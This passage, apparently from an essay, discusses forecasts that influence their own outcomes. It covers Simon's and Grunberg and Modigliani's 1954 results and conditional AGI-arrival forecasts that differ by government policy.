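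In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a public forecast can be accurate even when people react to it, under fairly general conditions. The main one is that a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in how people respond. But finding that forecast requires knowing how they will respond, and nobody has measured that for AI. A forecaster who adjusts the published number to allow for their response also becomes harder to trust, because readers can't tell how much of the number is strategy rather than prediction.

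Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which avoid part of the problem. A forecaster might give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2032 if governments do nothing and 15% if they limit the largest training runs. Publishing those figures may change which policy governments choose without making either figure wrong. Officials can also see what difference their decision would make. But governments will adopt only one of the policies, so nobody can ever score the forecast for the other.
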